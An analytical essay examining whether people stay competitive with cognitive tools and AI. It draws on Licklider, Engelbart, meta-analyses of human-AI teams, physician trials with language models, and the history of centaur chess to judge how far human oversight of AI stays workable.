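# Do People Keep Pace with Their Own Cognitive Tools? The Historical Evidence

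## The claim that tools keep people competitive, and how to test it

A cognitive tool is a device or program that does part of a mental task, such as calculating, finding a route or choosing a move in a game. Tally sticks and maps are old examples, and pocket calculators, satellite navigation and chess programs are newer ones. Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades what happens to people who work with these tools. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this research more important, because an AI system can do a much larger share of a task than a slide rule could, and sometimes all of it.

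In one hopeful view of AI, people have always made new tools part of their own abilities, so people who use AI will stay about as capable as AI. Oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what an AI system does and to correct or stop it, would then stay workable. Because this view is based on a claim about history, it can be tested against past cases, at least in part.

### The argument from tool use

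The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the view in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects but remained tools that people used. They argue against seeing AI as something like a separate species that is becoming superintelligent.

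Narayanan and Kapoor first shift the subject from intelligence to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have vastly more power than their distant ancestors had, despite little biological difference, because of knowledge and technology. The fair comparison is therefore between AI and people who have AI, since the people who matter to the outcome won't be working with bare brains. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of the word "intelligence" in which AI comes out ahead in that comparison. They write that human intelligence is special partly because of its ability "to subsume other intelligences into our own". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up published after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 model, adds that progress in AI will often strengthen both sides of the comparison, since a better model is also a better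 tool.

They allow that people have important limits, especially speed. Machines far outperform people at chess for this reason, and a person teamed with an AI "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". But they think few real-world tasks resemble chess. Where superhuman speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

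For many other tasks, they expect a different limit, irreducible error, which remains for any predictor because the outcome is partly chance. If trained people already work close to that limit, a more capable machine can do only slightly better. On this basis they made two predictions that, to their credit, could prove wrong. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people (especially teams with simple automated tools) at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Forecasting contests can test the first prediction.

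They then make a conditional claim about oversight, that controlling AI systems becomes "much more tractable" if the systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. They have other grounds for optimism about control, mostly engineering practices such as audits and fail-safes, so the rest of their position could still hold if the argument from tool use failed. But an audit still needs somebody who can understand the findings.

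"Speed" in this argument has to mean more than quick reactions, because a chess player with a week to think still cannot examine as many positions as a chess engine can in moments. The follow-up essay accordingly describes "loads of computation" as giving AI a decisive speed advantage, and argues that forecasting has a simpler computational structure. If speed is read that broadly, the exception is hard to limit. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply on Substack, oliviahelens points to protein structure prediction, where there was no time pressure and AI went far beyond what people had managed. A defender could answer that this was mass computation too. That may be right, but then the exception covers every task on which enough computing helps, and nobody knows in advance how many of those there are.

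The same critic objects, more basically, that treating the person and the AI as one unit makes the argument true by construction, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. This objection has some merit. Anyone who has the machine can copy its answer, and a child with a chess engine can play as well as the engine. On that reading, the claim cannot be false and gives us no information about people.

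Narayanan and Kapoor must mean more than that, because on the trivial reading chess would be no exception, since the child with an engine matches the engine. They count chess as an exception because the human partner has almost nothing left to add. So the claim to test is that on most tasks people will *keep adding something* as the machines improve.

### Riders and horses

The idea of person and computer as partners is about as old as interactive computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported that he had tracked his own working hours and spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. He proposed that computers take over this clerical work while people set the goals, frame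 the hypotheses and judge the results.

Licklider called the partnership "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only the brain could do. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. By his reckoning, that left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also described a kind of system that an outsider could easily mistake for a partnership. Engineers set out to automate a job completely, fall short, and leave people to do the parts they could not feasibly automate. He called such a system a "humanly extended machine" and said the people in it are there "more to help than to be helped".

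Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was more optimistic in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He thought a person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited". Better equipment, language, methods and training could each improve it, each improvement would lead to others, and he saw no particular reason not to expect gains like those in personal travel since the days of horseback and sail. The person's native intelligence would stay the same, and the amplified intelligence would belong to the larger system of person, tools and training. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim comes fairly directly from this view. The philosopher Andy Clark restated the premise in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he called it "our basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems.

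Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI research and development because they expect superintelligent AI to end in human extinction, also use a horse analogy. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens with the answer "No". It compares augmented people facing a superintelligence to cyborg horses, built with 1908 technology, facing Ford's Model T. They argue that a cyborg horse as fast as a racecar is possible in principle, but that nobody would build one before the racecar or at about the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years.

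They go into the most detail on brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a machine. Screens already get words into people's heads quite well, they point out, so an implant would have to do something much harder, such as loading a skill, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores one. A partial understanding might help AI researchers first. An AI could also do whatever an implant let a person do, but far faster and while running far more computers. They still favor research on human augmentation, because smarter people might help find a way out of the danger.

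Engelbart compares the person to a rider who switches from a horse to a car, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare the person to the horse. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares's case about implants does not really apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that people can use tools without changing their brains and gain from each improvement in those tools. The point that AI can also use tools does apply to them, because once software can do whatever the person was doing with it, the person is no longer needed to operate it. The record of a particular task can sometimes show whether this has happened and how long it took, which neither comparison can do.

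### What the tool leaves behind

People can do well with a tool without learning anything from it. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) gave educational researchers terms for this distinction. Effects *with* a technology are the changes in what people can do while they use it, and effects *of* a technology are the changes that remain when they work without it. The paper's example is an expert abacus user, who calculates better with the abacus in front of her (an effect *with*). She may also calculate better without it because she has internalized the procedure (an effect *of*).

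Salomon and colleagues thought both effects depended on what they called mindful engagement, meaning deliberate effort rather than habit. They cite Rachel Mintz's 1988 doctoral thesis at Tel Aviv University, which found that students' reported effort correlated with their results when they used a fully interactive ecology simulator. With a non-interactive simulator, initial ability was the better predictor. The study relied on students' own reports of effort, so it is weak evidence on its own.

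In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) attacked what he called the "fingertip effect", the belief that people will make good use of a support as soon as it is within reach. He reported that students with word processors mostly fixed spelling, made small corrections, and enjoyed the neat printouts. Experienced writers used the same programs to restructure their texts, which they had already been doing by hand. In this case, the people who already had the skill got the most from the tool, which is a problem for the view that people absorb tools automatically.

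In *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, divided cognitive tools into two kinds. He called the abacus, the slide rule and the map *complementary* cognitive artifacts because, after enough practice, an expert can put the object aside and use a mental copy of it. He called the mechanical calculator, satellite navigation and machine-learning systems *competitive* because they amplify what people can do, but without them people are "no better than when we started". The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, tightened the definition of a complementary tool to one whose practiced user can do the task mentally at a similar level of skill. He also added to the definition of competitive tools that people may end up worse than they began.

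Krakauer offers examples but no measurements, and his division of tools into "complementary" and "competitive" looks too clean. If Salomon and colleagues are right about engagement, the same tool could leave a residue in one user and none in another. It is safer to use the two terms to describe what a tool did to particular people who used it in a particular way. A simple way to test that effect is to take the tool away and measure how well those people perform without it.

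Salomon and colleagues described two ways of judging a person working with a computer: by their joint product, or by the person's own part in it. They warned that the joint view overlooks the person's contribution once computers become clever enough. They were already asking about automatic systems that replace the pilot in a dangerous landing, and about a future in which diagnostic programs are so good that a novice doctor only handles data. Perkins largely shared the joint view. He argued that how easily a person can get at knowledge matters, and that it makes little difference whether the knowledge is inside or outside the head. But he made an exception for "higher-order knowledge", meaning a field's problem-solving strategies and its standards of explanation and justification. He thought this should mostly be in the person's head, because people draw on it from moment to moment in every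 setting.

The exception covers exactly what an overseer needs. A firm that wants its accounts done correctly need not care whether a person or a machine does the arithmetic, but someone who has to judge the machine needs some ability at the task that doesn't come from it. Otherwise she has nothing of her own to check its answer against. She could consult a second machine, but then she would have to be able to judge that one.

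### Four measurements

Claims about people keeping pace with their tools tend to confuse several quantities. Distinguishing four of them is enough to avoid this, provided that all four are measured on the same tasks and scored the same way.

- *Unaided skill* is how well a person does the task with the tool taken away.
- *Machine alone* is how well the machine does it with no person involved.
- *Team performance* is how well the two do it together.
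- *Human contribution* is team performance minus machine alone. It is negative when the person makes the machine's results worse.

The table follows an invented profession for six years. The scores are correct answers out of 100, and the machine improves every year.

| Year | Unaided skill | Machine alone | Team performance | Human contribution | Team minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 66 | 26 | 6 |
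| 2 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 17 | 12 |
| 3 | 59 | 68 | 78 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 57 | 79 | 84 | 5 | 27 |
| 5 | 54 | 88 | 89 | 1 | 35 |
| 6 | 50 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 45 |

The team improves every year, so a professional on it would have good reason to feel more capable than ever, even as the human contribution falls from 26 points to nothing. The machine overtakes the unaided person in year 3, but the pair still beats the machine for three years because the person can fix some of its mistakes. Someone who looked only at the scores from years 3 to 5 could truthfully report that people and machines do best together, but could not tell how long that would last.

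The last column shows why "people with the tool beat people without it" does not test the claim. That comparison is team performance minus unaided skill, and a line of arithmetic splits it in two:

team − unaided = (team − machine alone) + (machine alone − unaided)

The first bracket is the human contribution. The second is the machine's lead over the person, which grows whenever the machine improves, whatever the person does. In year 6 the benefit of having the tool is the largest on record, at 45 points, and all of it comes from the second bracket. The benefit rises by 39 points between years 1 and 6, but 10 of those points come from people getting worse without the tool. Comparing the team with the unaided person can also show a benefit when the person makes the machine's results worse. If the unaided person scores 60, the machine 90 and the team 80, the person gains 20 points from using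 the tool, even though the team scores 10 points less than the machine would alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on tests with professionals in realistic conditions, which they rightly prefer to exam-style benchmarks. They report that these "uplift" studies generally find modest benefits, more from assisting workers than from replacing them. Such a study is a good way to learn whether a product is worth having, but it can't show whether the worker adds anything unless it also tests the machine by itself.

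One weakness of the fourth measurement is that it depends on how broadly the task is defined. A person contributes nothing when a calculator does long division, but nearly everything when using one to produce a set of accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving to wider tasks in this way, toward specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. A human contribution of zero on one task therefore doesn't refute their view, but it would count heavily against it if the contribution fell to zero on the wider tasks too.

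A net figure also hides how many errors a person fixed and how many they introduced. Suppose the machine gets 95 answers out of 100 right. One person corrects three of its five errors but changes three of its right answers to wrong ones. Another approves everything without looking. Both teams score 95, so each person's net contribution is zero, although the first caught most of the machine's errors. Assessing oversight requires counting the catches and the false corrections separately, and knowing how serious the missed errors were.

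## When adding a person improves on the machine alone

A person can improve on the results of a machine that is better than she is, provided the two make different errors. Researchers call this complementarity. How much the person adds depends on how different the errors are and how large the gap in skill is, both of which can be quantified with standard statistics.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate the price of a house, and neither runs too high or too low on average. Write s_h for the typical size of the person's errors (their standard deviation), s_m for the typical size of the machine's, and r for the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 when the errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The team's answer is a weighted average, with weight w on the person's estimate and 1 − w on the machine's.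 Its error variance, which is the average squared error, is

w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m

and the weight on the person that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s_m² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

In 1969, J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger published this rule for combining forecasts. The best weight for the person's estimate falls to zero when r = s_m/s_h. If the person's errors are twice the size of the machine's, this happens at a correlation of 0.5.

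The table sets the machine's error size at 1, so that its variance alone is also 1, and the correlation at 0.2.

| Person's error size | Best weight on the person | Variance at the best weight | Variance at equal weights | Weight above which she does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.997 | 4.65 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 7.00 | 0 |

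The person's contribution shrinks quickly as their errors grow relative to the machine's. Someone as accurate as the machine cuts the error variance by 40 percent. Someone whose errors are twice as large cuts it by 9 percent, and someone whose errors are four times as large cuts it by about a quarter of one percent.

She also has to know how far to defer. If her errors are twice the machine's, her opinion should get one seventh of the weight, which a professional with twenty years' experience may find unnatural. If the two split the difference, the variance is 1.45 times the machine's own, so the team would do better without her. The range of weights that help narrows as her errors grow. When they are four times the machine's, any weight above about 3 percent does harm.

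These figures use the same weight in every case. Someone who could tell which of the machine's answers were wrong could overrule only those and do far better than the table shows. Psychologists were debating whether people can do this long before personal computers existed.

### Formulas and broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as who would do well in training or break parole. In nearly all of his roughly twenty studies, the formula did at least as well as the clinician. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies and found the formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 percent, with the rest roughly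 tied. Many of these formulas were simple enough for a clerk to work out by hand.

Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula predicts, from a man's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should overrule it. Broken legs are too rare in the data for the formula to account for them, but a person understands at once that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

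A person can notice a rare fact that a formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person involved, but people tend to see such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in 1989 that when clinicians were free to overrule a formula, they did so wrongly more often than rightly.

### Pairs in the laboratory

Most of that research compared the person with the formula. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that also tested the two together. It expresses each of the 370 comparisons from these experiments as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, so that results measured on different scales can be analyzed together. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect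 and 0.5 a medium one.

On the measures the experimenters chose, the pairs did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone performed better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone performed better, the pair fell short of the AI (g = −0.54), so adding a person reduced performance. In over 95 percent of the systems, the person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, so people could make the result worse.

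One of the experiments shows the split clearly because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the pair 69 percent, four points worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the pair 90 percent, 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, which would mean that the people who most need its help are the worst at using it.

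Part of the average loss may come from using the better of two scores as the benchmark, since in a small experiment the better score is partly due to luck. But this would make the results look worse in both groups of experiments, and the group with stronger people still showed a clear gain.

The kind of task mattered too. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they seemed to do better (g = 0.19). That gain could be chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. This result seems to favor Narayanan and Kapoor's argument most, because they expect people to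 move toward broader tasks, which have more parts to divide between person and AI.

Most of the experiments predate today's AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, do not show the overall loss. People might therefore work better with better systems. To test this, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) ran a new analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers made small checks. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 suitable papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

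The pattern was much the same. Pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding is tentative because the analysis examined many such features without correcting for their number. The more important weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI by itself, so the comparison with the better partner rests on those alone.

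### Counting the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to find out what people do wrong, which averages like these don't explain. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also received an AI program's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The program uses only the X-ray, so only the radiologists ever had the history. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the standard.

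The researchers scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. They calculated that an ideal combination of program and radiologist would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had something to add, though not much.

The clinical history made the radiologists' estimates slightly more accurate, but the AI predictions made no difference on average. The radiologists weren't ignoring the program, because their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to its predictions when they could see them. The predictions helped when the program was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

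Agarwal and colleagues compared this behavior with correct reasoning about probabilities and found two errors. The radiologists gave the program's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight (0.26, where 1 is correct) and their own judgment nearly full weight (0.88). They also treated the program's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that one patient in five has a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients who have the condition as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 percent. If the program detects the same shadow and also reports 50 percent, its report adds no new information, and she should keep her estimate. If she treats the report as a second piece of evidence, she multiplies the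 odds by four again and arrives at 80 percent. Even if she gives it only a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, as the radiologists did, she ends up at about 59 percent.

Giving good advice too little weight would not by itself have hurt the radiologists, because they would still have moved in the right direction, only not far enough. But they also double-counted, behaving as if r in the combination formula were zero when it was not, and this can move a person in the wrong direction.

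The researchers then worked out how a hospital should divide the cases, given how radiologists behave. Most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions, and few to a radiologist with AI help. If missing a diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists stay involved in about half the cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, has since argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). People still do substantial work under such an arrangement, but they do much of it without the tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people absorb their tools.

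### Doctors and language models

The radiologists used a 2019 image classifier that gave only probabilities. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can discuss a case and explain its answers, so it might help doctors more. Several trials since 2024 have tested doctors working with such models and have also scored the models alone.

In the best-known trial, by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases using their usual reference sources, and some also had OpenAI's GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the trial as the most rigorous test of its kind that it identified. Access to GPT-4 made no measurable difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

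In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues treated that result as a design problem. They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticized both. Seventy doctors used it, some before forming their own view and others after.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of a model that cites medical sources and let them revise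 their own.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74 | 76 | 92 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75 | 85 | 87 to 90 | −2 to −5 |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | 75 | 82 | 87 to 90 | −5 to −8 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 | −19.6 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 | −4.9 |

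The scores are percentages, but each trial scored its cases differently, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Everett and colleagues give both 87 and 90 percent for the model alone and report no statistically significant difference between the model and the pairs. The dermatology model's 87.5 percent is calculated from the paper's counts of who was right when.

Doctors did not improve on the model in any of these trials. In a further trial, Goh's group asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that using GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone.

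In the kidney trial, the doctors lost points by deferring too little to GPT-5. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they had gotten wrong and GPT-5 had gotten right. GPT-5's wrong suggestions almost never misled them.

The dermatologists made errors both when the model was wrong and when it was right. The model was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the model was right. Correcting a third of the model's errors was useful, but the physicians lost about two right answers for every error they corrected.

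The model's citations affected whether physicians kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, but the effect is worrying because citations are supposed to help people check the model's answers.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs in the transcripts that when doctors pasted in their own diagnosis with the case, the model's supposedly independent analysis leaned toward it. This makes the doctor's and the model's errors more correlated, which removes much of the benefit of a second opinion.

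The gap in skill between physicians and AI models has become large on some tests. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, a September 2026 comparison on about 150 primary-care cases, physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for the diagnostic tests they would order, and the best model scored 90.3. For initial treatment, the scores were 61.2 and 86.6.

The same comparison, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), found that 20.7 percent of the physicians' cases were poor or very poor, versus 4.7 percent of that model's.

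All of this evidence comes from written cases, which summarize the patient for the doctor. In a clinic, somebody has to examine the patient, notice what is odd and decide what to write down, and that is when "broken legs", the unusual facts that should override a prediction, come to light. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat humans in only 33 percent of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now old, but a doctor probably still adds more in a clinic than the written-case trials suggest, because she has information that the model lacks.

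### Untrained pairs

Defenders of human-AI teams reply that participants had little chance to learn how to work with the AI. Most spent an hour or less with the system and never found out which of their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. Few of the studies gave people feedback on outcomes, and those that did showed somewhat better team results. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. The finding is tentative, but it makes sense, since people can't learn how much to rely on an AI without seeing whether its answers turn out to be right.

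Practice changes how people treat the machine. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced a program to detect blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the cases the program flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. We can't tell from agreement rates whether they learned that the program was usually right or stopped checking so carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. Patient deaths did not change, which is mildly reassuring.

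The reply is partly right. Doctors came much closer to the model with Everett and colleagues' redesign than in Goh's trial, so bad design caused some of the loss. But training people to weigh the machine's advice correctly can achieve no more than the best combination of the two offers. For the chest X-rays, that was an improvement from 0.85 to 0.88, and a better program would leave less to gain unless the radiologists also improved or had information it lacked. Chess players, who have practiced with their machines for decades, are a stronger test of what training can do.

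In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that developers usually test AI models without people, and that this steers them toward replacing people. They call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. "Centaur" is a chess term for a person and a machine playing as one.

*AI should not be an imitation game*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project page, describes the performance of a human-AI team as a function f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. An evaluation would report the performance of the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the team, f(K, L). It would also estimate how much one more minute of human time adds, which an employer would want to know anyway.

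Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026). They suggest starting with software developers who fix real problems in published code, and testing the developers' unaided skill before and after.

Better measurement alone would not give people anything to add. It might encourage developers to build systems that are strong where people are weak, but a customer who finds that the model does just as well without a person has little reason to pay for one. Trials with people are also slow and expensive, and the Stanford group is still preparing its own. Scoring the model by itself on the same tasks is cheap by comparison, but most of the experimenters in the 2026 meta-analysis did not do it, even though they had already paid for participants.

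## Chess: how long the human contribution lasted

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. About ten years later, chess programs, known as engines, were stronger than any person even on ordinary personal computers. But for some time after Deep Blue's win, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine working alone. The record of how long that lasted is unusually clear because every game has a result and it is easy to have an engine play by itself.

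Kasparov held the first prominent trial of a partnership between player and computer in León, Spain, in June 1998, and called the format Advanced Chess. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a computer at the board, and their match ended 3–3. Kasparov had won 4–0 a month earlier, when they played quick games without computers. Both men probably played better chess with computers than they could have alone, but Kasparov explained in a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books* that the machines had wiped out his advantage in calculating tactics.

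The Freestyle tournaments, which began online in 2005, let players use any programs, any hardware and any number of helpers. Grandmasters with strong computers entered the first one, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" could beat both a strong computer and a strong player who had a machine but a worse process. Some people now call this Kasparov's law. One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, and this one could hold only while engines made mistakes that a well-organized amateur could find.

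### What the person did

An engine examines possible continuations to a certain depth, called its horizon, and scores the positions it reaches. A score of 0.00 means the game is level. Anything beyond the horizon doesn't count toward the score. The engine also spends little time on moves that look bad early, so it can miss a good idea that begins with an apparent loss.

People could work on both weaknesses. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who directed a large Freestyle event, listed what they did in his report on it, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel 2014). They managed the clock, picked the lines that deserved deeper analysis, ran several engines side by side, chose between moves the engines scored about equally, and used general knowledge of how certain kinds of position develop. They also chose openings that suited them. Nickel recalled that in the Freestyle events of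 2005 to 2008, centaurs did best when they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare.

One position from the 2014 event shows how much this could matter. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won with a queen check, but several engines rated that move as roughly level because it depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared about ten moves later. He trusted them and chose a simpler line, which led to an even endgame. In later tests, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes. When the testers entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes's opponent had noticed the check during the game because he was running a different engine, Komodo.

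None of this requires being very good at chess. The economist Tyler Cowen used Freestyle chess as a model for future jobs in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, he recalled that the person usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed, rather than adding chess judgment to the machine's. This helps explain how amateurs could beat grandmasters. It also means that a program that was better at comparing programs could take over the job.

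### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 per game. With a lead of 800, the power is 0.01 and the expected score is about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player would then expect about one point, for example from two draws.

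The best chess engines are now rated about 800 points above the best human players. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, had a rating of about 2,840 at the end of 2025, while the best versions of Stockfish were rated about 3,650 on engine rating lists. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings almost entirely against other engines. Players have learned a good deal from engines, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

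Finding out whether a person can still help an engine requires comparing human-engine teams with engines playing alone, because the gap by itself does not show this.

### Freestyle teams against engines

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan made the largest such comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013). He compared 850 performances from the eight main Freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone. He used Stockfish 4, a much later engine, to measure how often each player chose the move that Stockfish ranked first, and how much worse the player's moves were on average than Stockfish's choices.

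The Freestyle teams had 8 of the 10 highest rates of matching the judge's moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, when equal strength would have given them about half. But their average error was slightly higher than the engines'. Average error is the more useful measure, because a player can match the judge's moves most of the time and still lose through a few bad mistakes. A person who picks moves that several engines agree on might well match more often yet have a slightly higher average error.

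The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. An earlier version of the study used the engine Rybka 3 as the judge, which may have flattered the many teams that used older versions of Rybka. Regan switched to Stockfish 4 because only its ancestor, under another name, existed in those years. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did, though Regan argued that this was enough to detect the overall quality of play. The engines with the lowest errors came mostly from a series of test matches with longer time limits than the Freestyle events, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra thinking time.

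The Freestyle Battle, held online from February to April 2014, gave a more direct test. Thirty invited entrants all played each other, and each could choose in every round to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and engines. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, a score of 53.5 to 42.5. That score corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

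Even this small lead is probably overstated, because the centaurs had White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black. If they had played the two colors equally often, they would have scored about 54 percent, a lead of about 30 points, which could easily be luck over so few games.

The result also depended on the opponent. The centaurs won 14 games and lost 8 against Stockfish, and beat Houdini five times without losing. Against Cryptic, a private engine on very powerful hardware, each side won four of the 30 games. The centaurs therefore had no lead over the best-equipped engine, although the difference in hardware complicates the comparison. Even the engines playing alone had human help, since their owners had prepared their opening moves. Anson Williams of England and his team won the tournament as a centaur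 entry, scoring 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

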